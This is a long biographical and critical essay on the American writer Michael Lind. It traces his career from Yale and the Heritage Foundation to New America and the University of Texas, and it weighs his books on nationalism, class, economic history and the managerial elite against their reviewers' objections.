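# Michael Lind: career, books and public views

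## Education, government work and magazine editing, 1962 to 1999

Michael Lind (born April 23, 1962) is an American writer on politics, history and economics. He co-founded the New America Foundation, a Washington think tank, in 1999 and has taught at the University of Texas at Austin since 2017. People read him largely for his analysis of class, which he began in his first book, *The Next American Nation* (1995). In *The new class war*, Rutherford (2023) credits Lind with foreseeing, in the 1995 book, the political realignment that later produced a surge of national populism.

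Lind went to public schools in Austin and then to the University of Texas, where he earned a BA with honors in 1982. He received a master's degree in international relations from Yale in 1985 and a law degree in Texas in 1988. At Yale he edited a conservative student magazine, *Scrutiny*, with support from William F. Buckley Jr., the founder of *National Review*, and he later became Buckley's research assistant. Accounts differ on when he held that job. David Brooks, in his *Weekly Standard* profile *Michael Lind* (1996), puts it before Lind's time at the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. John Coyne, in *The Washington Times* (2020), connects it with *Gratitude*, Buckley's 1990 book.

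From 1988 to 1990 Lind worked on Heritage's State Department Assessment Project, then joined the department as assistant to the director of its Center for the Study of Foreign Affairs. A biography from the University of Toronto's Munk School dates that job to 1990 and 1991.

Lind was executive editor of *The National Interest*, a foreign-policy quarterly that Irving Kristol published, from 1991 to 1994. He then worked at *Harper's* (1994 to 1995), *The New Republic* (1995 to 1996) and *The New Yorker* (1996 to 1997), before returning to *Harper's* as Washington correspondent in 1998 and 1999. Two articles from 1995 fit these dates. *For a New Nationalism*, a manifesto he wrote with the journalist John B. Judis for The New Republic in March, identifies him as a senior editor of *Harper's*. By October the libertarian writer Virginia Postrel was calling him a senior editor of *The New Republic*,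 in *Overclass Rules* for Forbes ASAP. His title at *The New Yorker* is less certain. He usually appears as a staff writer, but the radio program Fresh Air introduced him as a senior editor in *Former conservative Michael Lind* (1996). He also published a Washington novel, *Powertown* (1996), and a book-length epic poem, *The Alamo* (1997).

### Neoconservatism and the break with the right

Neoconservatism was the movement of anti-Soviet American liberals who moved right from the late 1960s. Kristol, its best-known figure, described a neoconservative as "a liberal who's been mugged by reality", a line that the Claremont Review of Books repeats. In an essay that the blog post *Original Neoconservatism* (2009) reprints, Lind calls the neoconservatism of the 1970s "paleoliberal" and places the movement's origins on the center-left. He has said that he broke with the movement because it changed,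 while his own views mostly stayed the same. In *Up From Conservatism* (1996), as Brooks quotes him, he wrote that his views had "scarcely changed since college" and that he had always wanted to restore the liberalism of 1932 to 1968.

Lind announced the break in the winter of 1995 in *Dissent*, a quarterly of the democratic left. His article, *Why Intellectual Conservatism Died*, starts from a mismatch between conservative voters, who were chiefly Protestant and heavily southern and western, and their spokesmen, who were mostly Catholic and Jewish intellectuals from the Northeast. These intellectuals, some of them neoconservatives and others members of Buckley's circle, combined free-market economics with religious traditionalism. Lind thought the arrangement had lasted because Buckley and his allies discredited their main rival for the voters, the conspiracy-minded John Birch Society, in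 the early 1960s. After 1988 the television preacher Pat Robertson turned his presidential campaign organization into the Christian Coalition, which gave conservative Protestants leaders of their own. Lind expected the intellectuals to drive Robertson out as they had the Birchers. Instead, after George H. W. Bush lost the 1992 election, they took up Robertson's "culture war" themselves.

Lind blamed their surrender on a long decline in standards. He wrote that the point of no return was supply-side economics, the doctrine that cutting taxes, especially for top earners, greatly increases growth. In his account, most serious intellectuals on the right did not believe it, but the movement made it a test of loyalty because rich Republicans wanted the tax cuts. He argued that reliance on foundation money lowered standards further. The leading neoconservative journals had come to depend on grants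 from four foundations (Olin, Smith-Richardson, Bradley and Scaife), and their editors avoided anything that might look liberal for fear of losing the next grant. Lind said explicitly that nobody had to give orders. He pointed to *Chronicles*, a magazine of the far-right "paleoconservatives", which lost its major foundation support after its editors quarreled with the neoconservatives.

Lind made these criticisms harsher in *Up From Conservatism*. He called intellectual conservatism little more than the "subsidized propaganda wing" of the Republican Party and said its party line tended to emerge from private "conservative summits". He also retold his quarrel with Robertson. According to the publisher's description of the book, he had accused Robertson of using anti-Semitic sources.

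Brooks, who had held a similar junior job at *National Review* a year or two before Lind, replied that this was a conspiracy theory, and that writers who had actually researched the movement found it fractured and perhaps close to breaking up. The charge has some force against the book but much less against the *Dissent* essay, since an editor can censor himself to keep a grant without any conspiracy. Brooks's other objection is harder to answer. A young man looking for the political heirs of Lyndon Johnson would not obviously go to *National Review*, or to Heritage, where Lind wrote op-eds against a national service plan from two Democrats in Congress. Lind said that the Republicans of the mid-1980s seemed to be moving toward the center, which might explain voting Republican but does not really explain working for those two employers.

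Buckley wrote in a column quoted by The Washington Times that Lind had done "everything to repudiate his past except change his name". Lind had declared conservative thought dead, and in *Dissent* he had judged a revival unlikely for at least a generation. In the fall of 1996, however, he wrote in *The New Yorker* that "intellectual vigor" was fast becoming Republican property, as *The Weekly Standard* noted with some glee in *Lind Loves the Right* (1996).

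### The Next American Nation

Lind had meanwhile proposed an alternative to both parties' programs, and his argument for it rests on his definition of a nation. In *Are We a Nation?* (1995), an extract from the book, he defines a nation as a historical community with a common language, folkways and vernacular culture, and he distinguishes it sharply from whatever government rules it.

He used the definition to argue against multiculturalists and "democratic universalists". Multiculturalists, mostly on the left, described the United States as a federation of five races. Lind answered that Americans of all five already share a language and a culture, and that "Hispanic" and "Asian and Pacific Islander" are bureaucratic labels that don't correspond to real ethnic subcultures. Democratic universalists, mostly on the right, held that belief in democracy is what makes someone American. Lind replied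 that two countries can be founded on the same idea and still be separate, and that Swedes who decided they were really Portuguese would still be Swedes. He concluded that a black atheist who grows up in Chicago is more American than an English conservative who immigrates as an adult, however much the Englishman knows about the Founding Fathers.

The political philosopher Harvey Mansfield reviewed the book in *Look, No Tocqueville!* (1995) for *The National Interest*, which Lind had left the year before. He thought Lind had left out the main thing, the proposition that all men are created equal. Abraham Lincoln said at Gettysburg that the nation began in 1776 with its dedication to that proposition. Mansfield complained that Lind never discusses it, yet relies on it throughout. This criticism seems right. By Lind's own account, Americans used race to decide who belonged to their nation for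 most of its history, so a common culture cannot by itself give them a reason to stop. Lind did claim Frederick Douglass and Martin Luther King Jr. as predecessors, but both men appealed to the proposition he passes over.

Americans have lived under one constitution since 1789, but Lind thinks this continuity hides three successive "republics", each with a different definition of who is an American.

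| Republic | Dates | The national community | Common ethic | Political creed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anglo-America | 1789–1861 | People of Anglo-Saxon or related Germanic descent | Protestant Christianity | Federal republicanism |
| Euro-America | 1875–1957 | People of European descent | Protestant or Catholic Christianity | Federal democracy |
| Multicultural America | 1972 onward | Five communities defined by race | Authenticity to one's own subculture | Centralized multicultural democracy |

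The gaps between the dates are revolutions, first the Civil War and Reconstruction and then the civil rights era. Lind counted the War of Independence as another and promised a fourth revolution in his subtitle. In his view, the civil rights revolution went wrong halfway, when the New Deal liberals who had begun it by removing racial classifications from the law lost control to advocates of racial preference. He put much of the blame on conservatives. He argued that the Nixon administration pioneered racial quotas in employment to set unionized white workers against black workers, and that the Reagan and Bush administrations encouraged racially drawn congressional districts.

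In this account, the winners were the "white overclass". Lind defined the term in a long extract that a contributor copied into the online forum thread *Do socialist politics have a future in the United States?*. He wrote that a class is a set of families who marry one another, share a way of life and hold most of the places in certain professions and public offices from one generation to the next. Every modern society, he argued, has an institutional elite of judges, generals, executives and the like, but the question of class arises only when one asks which families they come from. Lind held that almost all of the American elite came from a single class. It had formed as the old Northeastern Protestant establishment married into the upwardly mobile descendants of European immigrants and of white Southerners and Westerners, and as inherited wealth merged into the credentialed professions.

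Money alone did not admit anyone. A Baptist with a state-college degree and a small business was probably outside the overclass however rich he was, while an Episcopalian with an expensive graduate degree and a modest salary was in. (Lind later rebuilt the idea around university credentials, as a theory of the managerial elite.)

Lind thought members of this class shared interests regardless of party. In *Up From Conservatism*, in a passage The Mises Review quotes mockingly, he attributed their support for immigration to a wish for cheap, nonunion household help. In the New Republic manifesto, he and Judis described them as withdrawing into private neighborhoods with private schools and private police. They warned of "Brazilianization", the splitting of a country along class lines, which they considered a more pressing danger than ethnic breakup.

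Lind's remedy was liberal nationalism, where "liberal" meant only that the state should be a liberal democracy. He wanted to end racial preferences, have the government actively reduce inequality, and in time see so much intermarriage that racial categories would lose their meaning. He called the resulting Fourth Republic "Trans-America". He proposed policies including zero net immigration, a "social tariff" on companies that invest abroad, national health insurance, public funding of education from kindergarten through college, and campaign finance reform.

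The manifesto is more cautious on trade. Judis and Lind accepted free trade in most goods but reserved the right to protect industries such as machine tools and semiconductors. They proposed to judge economic policy solely by whether it raises or lowers the incomes of most Americans in the long run. This is economic nationalism, the use of trade, industrial and immigration policy to strengthen a nation's own industry and workers. The Washington Examiner's *Michael Lind's class war* reports that the economist Paul Krugman called Lind ignorant for suggesting that productivity growth might not raise American wages in the face of foreign competition. The reviewer thinks Lind was right.

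*Dissent* reviewed the book warmly in *Sins of the Overclass*, which praised Lind for finding a word that clarified a new social situation and compared "overclass" with Marx's "reserve army of the unemployed". The word caught on quickly, and *Newsweek* put it on its cover at the end of July 1995.

Michael Barone, a political journalist, liked it much less. In Reason's *National Velcro* he admired Lind's picture of American nationhood but rejected nearly all the conclusions Lind drew from it. Barone wrote that America has always had a top 20 percent and that this one is easy to enter, noting that Bill Clinton, Bob Dole and Colin Powell did not grow up rich. But Lind had explicitly distinguished a class from an income bracket, and he had not denied that outsiders could rise, only that they often did. Settling the matter would require knowing the family origins of a great many office-holders,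 not just a few famous ones. Lind's own evidence is not much better. He relied on the makeup of Ivy League student bodies and on lists of tastes (pâté against peanut butter, squash against bowling) that he admitted were clichés.

Barone also thought the program amounted to a European welfare state of about 1960, and that voters did not want it. He argued that they had repeatedly rejected candidates who advocated redistribution or trade protection, from John Connally to Jesse Jackson. His view of protection now looks too confident, since Donald Trump won the presidency in 2016 while promising tariffs.

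Russell (1997), writing from the left in *The Limitations of a Neo-Nationalist*, argued that Lind's nationalism undermines his economics. In Russell's view, Lind cannot call for a militant labor movement because it would divide the nation, so he looks for his revolution among the powerful, in a "counter-elite" that would gather around Congress and the military. Lind did want stronger unions, but Russell pointed out that his only means of strengthening them were restricting immigration and penalizing companies that moved production abroad, both of which are things a government does for workers. Lind's book is about how ordinary people lost power, so the lack of a role for workers themselves is a real gap.

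### Hamilton's Republic and Vietnam

Lind compiled the anthology *Hamilton's Republic* (1997) to show that his nationalism had a long history. He calls the tradition democratic nationalism, meaning a strong national government that builds up industry and serves a single people. He traces it from Alexander Hamilton, the first treasury secretary, through Lincoln to Theodore Roosevelt, as he and Judis had done in 1995. It is questionable whether these men belong together. Hamilton was clearly a nationalist, but "democratic" describes him rather badly, since he proposed at the Constitutional Convention that the president and senators serve for life during good behavior. Lincoln was both a nationalist and a democrat, but he credited his first principles to Thomas Jefferson, whom Lind casts as Hamilton's great opponent. Lind can reasonably say that members of a tradition of statecraft need not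 agree on everything. There is certainly an economic continuity from Hamilton's support for manufactures to Lincoln's tariffs and railroads, but the democratic part looks more like something later nationalists added.

In *Vietnam: The Necessary War* (1999), Lind defended a position that suited almost nobody. He treated Vietnam as one battle in the Cold War and agreed with hawks that the United States had to fight it in the mid-1960s, because its allies and enemies would otherwise have doubted its willingness to defend anyone. But he also held that the costs had to stay within what the American public would bear, and that by 1968 they no longer did, so Richard Nixon was wrong to carry on for another four years. His whole case depends on credibility, and the main objection is that America's major alliances in Europe and Asia survived the fall of South Vietnam in 1975. If outright defeat did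 them so little harm, it is not clear why declining to fight would have been ruinous. Lind answered that the defeat did do harm, and pointed to Soviet-backed gains in the Third World in the later 1970s. But several of those gains had local causes, including the collapse of Portugal's African empire and the revolution in Ethiopia, and it is hard to say how many would have been prevented if Saigon had held out.

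## Co-founding New America and writing American history, 1999 to 2017

In 1999 Lind co-founded the New America Foundation, now called New America, with Ted Halstead, Walter Russell Mead and Sherle Schwenninger. In *A Tribute to Ted Halstead* (2020), Anne-Marie Slaughter wrote that they wanted to nurture a new generation of public intellectuals and develop policies that went beyond the orthodoxies of right and left. The blog post *Funding big ideas, continued* (2003) quotes an early mission statement about a "dearth of new thinking" on both left and right and too little investment in young policy thinkers. The blogger thought almost any organization could have written it, but approved of New America's practice of paying young scholars and journalists.

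Halstead, who was about thirty, served as president for eight years and found the donors. By the time he left in 2007, New America had a budget of $10 million a year. Lind was its first fellow and later held the title of Whitehead Senior Fellow. His role was mostly intellectual. According to New America's biography of him, he and Schwenninger founded its American Strategy and Economic Growth programs, and Lind was policy director of the second. He also helped lead the Next Social Contract Initiative, which worked on social insurance. Some biographies list him as its co-director, but the Clements Center in Texas lists him as its policy director.

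The Economic Growth program commissioned *The Way Forward* (2011), which called for several years of heavy public investment while households paid down their debts. In 2013 Lind and three co-authors published *Expanded Social Security*, a plan to supplement the existing earnings-based pension with a flat benefit for all retirees. New America now lists both Economic Growth and Next Social Contract as former programs.

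New America is also known for work by people other than Lind. Peter Bergen, one of its vice presidents, credits Len Nichols's health program with much of the thinking behind the Affordable Care Act of 2010. Barry Lynn's Open Markets program campaigned against corporate concentration, while Lind generally defends large companies. New America dismissed Lynn and his team in 2017, after Lynn had criticized Google, a major donor. Slaughter, then its president, denied that Google had improperly influenced the decision. Lind had warned in *Dissent* that reliance on grants leads editors to censor themselves, and New America, which depended on donations, was open to the same suspicion.

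### The Radical Center

Halstead and Lind set out the foundation's politics in *The Radical Center* (2001). They argued that Americans had entered the information age with the ideologies, institutions and parties of the industrial age. Their clearest example was health insurance, which most workers got from an employer. That arrangement suits people who stay at one company for decades but not people who change jobs often or work as contractors. In VOA's *Authors Describe the 'Future of American Politics'* (2001), Halstead says both parties had noticed such changes but only tinkered because they were afraid of offending their ideological factions.

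The two men wanted to end the link between jobs and health insurance. Everyone would have to buy private coverage under government supervision, with help for the poorest. They also proposed a "progressive privatization" of Social Security and wanted to abolish the corporate income tax, introduce a national consumption tax and simplify the income tax. Schools would get uniform funding across the country. At the time, Mississippi spent about $4,000 a year on the average student and New Jersey $12,000.

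They recommended instant runoff voting to loosen the two parties' hold on politics. Under this system, voters rank the candidates. If nobody wins a majority of first choices, officials eliminate the weakest candidate and transfer those ballots to the voters' next choices. Lind said that third-party candidates could then run without "wrecking the chances" of the major-party candidate their supporters liked second best. Popular politicians blocked in a primary by their own party's extremes could also run in the general election.

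One critic joked that the radical center was the place "where good intention meets fat chance". Compulsory insurance angered conservatives and private pensions angered liberals, so neither party had much reason to pass the whole package. Halstead replied that the strain on Social Security and the decline of lifelong employment would force change. He was partly right about health. In 2010 Congress required most people to have insurance, and Radical Middle Newsletter lists Halstead and Lind among the early advocates of that idea. The Heritage Foundation had published a version of it in 1989, when Lind worked there. But Congress also penalized large employers that failed to offer coverage, which strengthened the link between jobs and insurance that the book proposed to cut. By 2013 Lind had switched from supporting the privatization of Social Security to supporting its expansion.

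### Three shorter arguments, 2003 to 2006

Lind's *Made in Texas* (2003) was the first book published under New America's imprint with Basic Books. He argued that George W. Bush represented an old Southern ruling class that lived off cheap labor and raw materials. He contrasted this class with the Texas of Lyndon Johnson, which used federal money to build dams, universities and advanced industry. In *What Lincoln Believed* (2005), he presented Abraham Lincoln as a follower of the Whig politician Henry Clay. He argued that Lincoln's main purpose was to prove that a democracy could survive, and that Lincoln did not believe in racial equality for most of his career.

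In *The American Way of Strategy* (2006), Lind argued that the purpose of foreign policy is to protect a free way of life at home, which Americans could lose to a foreign enemy or to the permanent mobilization needed to keep one out. He therefore wanted the United States to stop trying to dominate other great powers and to share the work of keeping order with them.

### Land of Promise

*Land of Promise* (2012) is a history of the American economy from independence to the financial crisis. Lind's central claim is that technology changes the economy first and that law and politics catch up thirty to forty years later. In the meantime institutions fit the economy less and less, and many voters turn to politicians who idealize a smaller-scale past. Then a crisis gives reformers the chance to rebuild. *What Will America Build Next?*, an extract from the book, describes three such cycles.

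| New technology | Years of drift | Nostalgic politician | Crisis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steam and telegraphy | 1830s–1860s | Andrew Jackson | Civil War |
| Electric and oil motors | 1890s–1930s | William Jennings Bryan | Great Depression |
| Computers | 1970s–2000s | Ronald Reagan | Great Recession |

The scheme works best for the Depression, when a government built for a country of farms and small firms had to deal with the collapse of an industrial economy. It works worst for the Civil War, which Americans fought over slavery. Steam-powered mills needed cotton, so they made slavery more profitable rather than obsolete.

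Lind is also somewhat inconsistent with his dates. He calls the order that follows each crisis a new "republic". Daily Kos' *Land of Promise* (2013) quotes him as writing that his earlier works had already made the case for three republics, the third beginning with the Depression and the Second World War. But in *The Next American Nation*, the third republic began with the civil rights revolution. A theory that rests on three cases is much easier to confirm if its author can change the starting dates.

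The people in this story belong to two traditions, which go back to Alexander Hamilton and Thomas Jefferson. Lind denies that either favored an unregulated market. In the Five Books interview *The best books on American Economic History*, he says Hamiltonians want government, business and banks to cooperate on large national projects. Jeffersonians want communities of small firms, small banks and small government, and are willing to use the state to protect them from big competitors. Lind traces the Jeffersonian view to the eighteenth century, when a "manufactory" was a sweatshop for people who had lost their land, so Jefferson and James Madison could not imagine a healthy republic in which most people worked for wages. He thinks they were wrong about the future, and that their suspicion of anything "big" lasted after the reasons for it were gone.

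Lind's verdict is very one-sided. He credits the Hamiltonians with the railroads, the highways, the internet, the single continental market and even the civil rights laws. He blames the Jeffersonians for weak infrastructure, antitrust laws that shelter small producers, and a system of tiny banks prone to panics.

He also blames them for most of what went wrong after 1976. In his account, the New Deal ended then because Jimmy Carter, not Reagan, began to deregulate one industry after another. Lind calls the period the "Great Dismantling" and holds it responsible for the collapse of unions, three decades of stagnant wages and an economy driven by speculation and debt.

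*Hamilton Shrugged*, James Pinkerton's favorable review of the book in The American Conservative, describes Lind's remedy. Lind accepts that robots would do most of the work in any factories that returned to America, so he wants government policy to raise wages in labor-intensive services such as health care. He calls this "service sector Fordism", after Henry Ford's belief that high wages and high profits support each other. The comparison is imperfect because Ford could pay more as each worker turned out many more cars, but a nurse cannot look after many more patients. Higher wages for nurses would therefore require higher prices or higher taxes.

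#### The case of the federal arsenals

Lind's best historical example is the development of interchangeable gun parts. Early gunsmiths made each musket individually, so a part from one would not fit another. French generals experimented with interchangeable parts in the eighteenth century, and Jefferson saw a demonstration while he was the American envoy in Paris. This required machine tools that could cut each part precisely enough to fit any gun. From Jefferson's time until the Civil War, federal arsenals worked on the problem at public expense. Craftsmen and contractors who learned the method there took it to shops they opened themselves. Europeans called it the "American System" of manufacturing, a name also used for Clay's program of tariffs, public works and national finance. Later manufacturers added electricity and the moving conveyor belt to create mass production.

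Lind compares the arsenals with the Defense Department agency whose research led to the internet. The arsenals could work for decades on something that was not yet profitable, which is good evidence against the view that American industry grew up without the state, but their history is poor evidence for his two traditions. Jefferson encouraged the idea in America, and the arsenals kept developing it under Jefferson, Madison and Jackson because the army wanted better guns, which a Jeffersonian could also want.

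The book closes with a weaker example. Hamilton founded a manufacturing society at Paterson, New Jersey, so that Americans could make goods they had been importing. Lind finds this project "reborn" in a foreign trade zone twenty miles away, where nearly ten thousand people work and companies get special customs treatment. But the companies there include car importers and an importer of frozen orange-juice concentrate. Lind says the aim is no longer to catch up with Britain but to join global supply chains without giving up strategic industries, which may be sensible policy but is very different from Hamilton's.

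#### What reviewers disputed

The Stanford historian Jack Rakove, in *Hamilton? Jefferson?*, found much to learn in the book but doubted that the founders offer lessons at all. They reasoned from their own experience, he wrote, and nobody can say what they would think if they had ours. He also objected that Lind mentions the states only in passing, although for much of the nineteenth century they did more than Washington to develop the economy. Lind is aware of the states' role, and points out in the interview that politicians who happily fund roads in their own states will denounce a national infrastructure bank. But if the states did more than Washington, then much of the country was built through the localism that Lind counts among its weaknesses.

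Rakove added that some national projects came too early, citing his colleague Richard White's work on the transcontinental railroads. From 1862, Congress supported these lines with land grants and credit on terms that The New Republic's *Capital Tracks* calls extravagant. White accepts that the railroads did much to shape the West, but MPR News' *The Transcontinental Railroads* (2015) reports his view that much of this might have been better left undone. This is a serious problem for Lind, who counts the railroads among the great Hamiltonian achievements. He has to show that they were worth their cost at the time Congress paid for them, and their later usefulness does not show this.

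A free-market reviewer in the *Claremont Review of Books* called it the worst survey of the American economy he had ever read. He found several contradictions, including two different figures for 1920s wage growth in one paragraph and two incompatible counts of stockholders seven pages apart. He also thought Lind was alone in believing that the Smoot-Hawley Tariff of 1930 had done some good.

The reviewer's larger argument is that America became the world's biggest economy with low federal spending, almost no income tax and little regulation. Lind replies, in effect, that it had the highest tariffs in the world at the time. Both descriptions are accurate, so we cannot tell from this period alone which policy caused the growth, or whether either did. The reviewer then blames bigger government for the slower growth since 1970, and notes that the economy grew faster even between 1923 and 1965.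 But most of those years fall under the New Deal order that Lind admires, so the comparison supports Lind's case more than the reviewer's.

In 2012 Lind predicted that the real wave of reform would come after Barack Obama, and that even if Republicans won the White House and both houses of Congress, they would have to find something other than tax cuts for everybody. They won all three in 2016, and the main law they passed in 2017 was a tax cut.

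### Libertarians and "enlightened nationalism"

In *Salon* in June 2013, Lind asked libertarians: if libertarianism was a good idea, "wouldn't at least one country have tried it?" He observed that none of the world's nearly two hundred countries had adopted the whole program of minimal government, free trade, open borders, legal drugs, no welfare state and no public schools.

Libertarians can reply that governments do not choose policies for their merits. Officials and groups that live on public money have reason to resist a smaller state, so the absence of a libertarian country may show only how powerful those opponents are. In 1787, nobody had tried a constitutional republic on the scale of the United States either, and Lind admires the men who did. These are good reasons not to treat his question as a refutation, but libertarians still have a problem of evidence, because they have to predict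 how their full program would work from countries that have adopted parts of it. The America of the 1870s, which the Claremont reviewer praised, is probably one of the closer cases, but it had public schools and very high tariffs.

Lind gave his own alternative, "enlightened nationalism", in *The Case for American Nationalism*, an essay for *The National Interest* in May 2015. On trade, he called for an "intelligent economic nationalism". This cannot have meant a return to nineteenth-century tariffs, since he had said in 2012 that protection helps a country catch up but tends to become counterproductive once it has caught up. His position is closer to the one at the end of *Land of Promise*, where he accepts world trade as long as the country keeps its strategic industries.

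In foreign policy he favored offshore balancing, which means letting the powers of each region check one another and stepping in only when one of them threatens to dominate. America's allies would take over much of their own defense. This seems hard to reconcile with his book on Vietnam, where he had argued that the United States had to fight because its allies would otherwise stop trusting it. He could argue that the Soviet Union no longer existed to exploit their doubts, though Russia had annexed Crimea only the year before.

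He had softened on immigration. In 1995 he wanted zero net immigration, but now he accepted long-term population growth, provided that newcomers could find a place in the economy and assimilate. He wanted to select them more for skills and less for family ties. This fits his analysis of class. He had accused the overclass of favoring immigration because it supplied cheap household help, and under a skills-based system, more immigrants would compete with the professionals in that class.

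## The University of Texas and the books on class and wages, 2017 to 2023

In 2017 Lind joined the LBJ School, the public affairs school that the University of Texas at Austin named after Lyndon Johnson. He was a professor of practice there, a post that universities give for professional experience rather than an academic research career. In Thinking Class's 2026 podcast interview *Why Britain And America Keep Betraying Their Working Class*, he said he tries to make his students stand up and give talks without preparation.

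Lind has probably left the LBJ School. The University of Texas at Austin's catalog page *Lyndon B. Johnson School of Public Affairs Faculty* lists him for spring 2022, but the university's listings for spring 2024 and spring 2026 do not. The school's own *Faculty* page did not include him in September 2026. Some biographies still give him the title.

Thinking Class also introduces Lind as a visiting professor at the University of Austin, a private institution separate from the University of Texas. The University of Austin's president, Carlos Carvalho, was a professor at the University of Texas for 15 years, according to the school's *Major* page.

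### Big Is Beautiful

Lind wrote *Big Is Beautiful* (2018) with Robert Atkinson, the head of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank. The book applies the argument of *Land of Promise* to current policy. Atkinson and Lind say that large companies produce more per worker than small ones, pay better, do more research and have better records on safety and job security. They want the government to stop favoring small firms and to apply the same rules to companies of every size.

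Their explanation is economies of scale. Lind said on Thinking Class that an industry like steel may start with a hundred competing companies but will end up with one or two, because the biggest can produce most cheaply. He added that, for this reason, John Maynard Keynes tried to persuade the British government to merge the country's many small cotton mills.

Comparing the averages for big and small firms doesn't show how much a small firm would gain by becoming big. Part of the gap comes from the kind of work, since many small firms are restaurants, shops and hair salons, where output per worker is low whatever the size of the company. Productive firms also tend to grow.

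Washington Monthly's *The Truth About Big Business* (2018) gives the antimonopoly reply. It points out that the number of small manufacturers had fallen by more than 35,000, or 13 percent, and that local banks and credit unions had shrunk in twenty years from nearly half of the banking industry to about a fifth. Atkinson and Lind had written that "on virtually every measure, big business is superior to small". Washington Monthly answers that large corporations came to dominate by bending markets and government policy in their favor. (The Open Markets Institute, which Barry Lynn's team set up after New America dismissed it, circulated an extract.)

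Banking shows why this dispute is hard to settle. Congress removed most limits on interstate branches in 1994, and large banks then bought many small ones. Policy clearly mattered, as the critics say. But the old limits were also a policy, one that protected small banks, and Lind would say that the large banks won once it was gone. The two sides agree that the number of new start-ups has fallen. ITIF's *Big Is Beautiful* (2018) lists an article by Atkinson and Lind titled "The Number of New Startups Is Down—and That's OK".

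Current Affairs' *Can Business Of Any Size Be Good?* (2018) finds the case for big firms compelling "if productivity is your only God". The reviewer thinks that pursuing only output per employee can ruin communities and the environment. Atkinson and Lind also count wages and safety in favor of big firms. However, they dismiss the Jeffersonian ideal of self-employed citizens as "producer republicanism", and productivity figures have no bearing on whether that ideal is good for democracy.

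### The New Class War

*The New Class War* (2020) is Lind's fullest account of who holds power in Western countries. In 1995 he had defined the overclass partly by family and marriage, but here he defined it mainly by university credentials. The Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, notes that his new name for it, the managerial elite, is a homage to James Burnham's *The Managerial Revolution* (1941). Burnham had been one of Leon Trotsky's chief American followers before he helped found the postwar conservative movement.

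Burnham argued that managers had replaced owners as the ruling class. Lind explained the process on Thinking Class. The typical owner in early industrial Britain ran his own firm and employed a few dozen people at most. Railroads and steel then required organizations far too large for one owner to run. These industries also created enough wealth for governments to build their own bureaucracies with tax revenue and for industrialists to endow foundations such as Rockefeller and Ford. Lind puts corporate managers, nonprofit executives and civil servants in one class because their income and power all come from their positions in these large organizations. In theory they earn those positions through exams and promotion, though he says family connections still help.

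Lind defines the working class as the majority without a university degree. This definition is rather crude, since it places a schoolteacher in the elite and a rich building contractor outside it. By 2026 Lind had doubts about it himself, saying that so many people now have some college education that the real divide may lie between those who go on to graduate or professional school and everyone else.

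#### The postwar bargain and its end

The Washington Examiner explains that Lind wants to make the managerial elite share power, as he believes it did in the mid-twentieth century. He doesn't think it can or should be overthrown. Law & Liberty's *Michael Lind and the Forgotten Consumer* says he traces that bargain to the First World War and the Depression, when the federal government had the classes cooperate under a system called corporatism. Workers had a say in the economy through unions, in politics through local party organizations, and in the culture through churches.

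Lind calls this ability to force concessions countervailing power, a term the economist John Kenneth Galbraith made famous in the 1950s. Workers cannot get it by voting alone. Lind argues that a party with every worker on its side would win every election, so each party that survives has the support of some workers, but workers control no party. In the United States, many seats are also safe, few people vote in primaries, and candidates need rich donors to compete. A union, however, could press a member of Congress throughout the two years between elections and threaten to hold the member's record against them at the next one.

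The bargain ended in the 1970s, in what Lind calls a neoliberal revolution "from above". As Jonathan Hearn, a scholar of nationalism, describes the economic part in *Michael Lind—Marx or List?* (2020), employers weakened labor by moving production to lower-wage countries and by bringing in immigrants, many of them illegally, who undercut wages at home. Lind said in 2026 that corporations and the government made a "conscious decision" to close American factories. Less than 6 percent of private-sector workers now belong to a union. Lind described the parties as mere brands that anyone can join by declaring himself a Democrat or a Republican.

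The decline of the churches fits this account less well. Lind thinks religious attendance falls in all urban industrial societies and that nobody is likely to reverse the trend. If so, no elite took this source of power away from workers, and it is unclear what could replace it.

According to Hearn, the book attributes the economic changes to offshoring and immigration. Automation is the obvious rival explanation, since American factories make far more per worker than they did in the 1970s. Lind can fairly argue that automation doesn't determine who gets the money it saves, and that a strong union could have bargained for a share. But he expects returning factories to be largely automated, so many of the lost jobs would probably have disappeared eventually even if no company had moved abroad.

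#### Power or money

Lind told Arizona PBS in 2022 that the book is "about power, not just about money". On this view, the usual remedies do not address workers' lack of power. Retraining helps the workers who get better jobs and leaves the others as weak as before. A basic income gives people money but no say in how much they get. Antitrust enforcement would move workers from large employers to small ones, where unions are usually less common.

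This seems right about retraining but too hasty about basic income. Someone with a guaranteed income can afford to turn down a bad job, and being able to walk away is a large part of bargaining power. Lind could reply that the people who set the payment could also cut it, but that is true of any benefit, including the Social Security pensions he wants to raise.

Lind's remedy, quoted in The Washington Times, is to return "decision-making power to the non-university-majority" in the economy, politics and culture. He calls the result democratic pluralism. Hearn adds that Lind wants tighter labor markets, so employers have to compete for workers.

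Berkowitz (2023), in *Bring Back Countervailing Powers*, considers the book one of the best guides to American politics. Bruce Frohnen, reviewing it for the Kirk Center, a conservative institute, found important insights in it but thought the analysis materialist and the solution just another program to "fix" the system. The charge of materialism is a little unfair, because Lind does give religion a place in his theory. But he values churches mostly for the leverage they give their members, which is not generally why people join them.

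Race is the more serious difficulty. *A Class War for Our Time*, a favorable 2020 review in American Greatness, reports that Anand Giridharadas accused Lind in *The New York Times* of a "massive blind spot". The reviewer treats "racial anxiety" as a distraction, and Lind also denies that bigotry was the main cause of the populist revolts. But a theory based on class alone cannot explain why black workers, who also lost their unions and factories, voted overwhelmingly against Trump in 2016.

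Lind's partial answer is that working-class people are not "economic automatons", and that religion, race and foreign policy also divide them between parties. This is sensible, but he is conceding that something other than lost power decided which workers revolted. The postwar bargain was also less generous than he suggests, since the 1935 labor law left out farm and domestic workers, many of whom were black.

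#### Populism reconsidered

By 2026 Lind had changed his mind about Brexit and Trump's 2016 victory. The host of Thinking Class reminded him that he had described Brexit as a working-class veto on the managerial settlement. Lind said that in 2016 one could still have called the two events a grassroots revolt, but that ten years later they looked like an "intra-capitalist battle".

Managers and technocrats are on one side. On the other side, small business owners have allied with billionaires who founded their own companies, such as Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg. Lind thinks this alliance is natural because a shopkeeper and a billionaire both dislike unions and regulators, and both believe they owe their success to themselves. The billionaires' part in it may not last, because professional managers usually take over when a founder dies or retires, as Tim Cook did after Steve Jobs at Apple.

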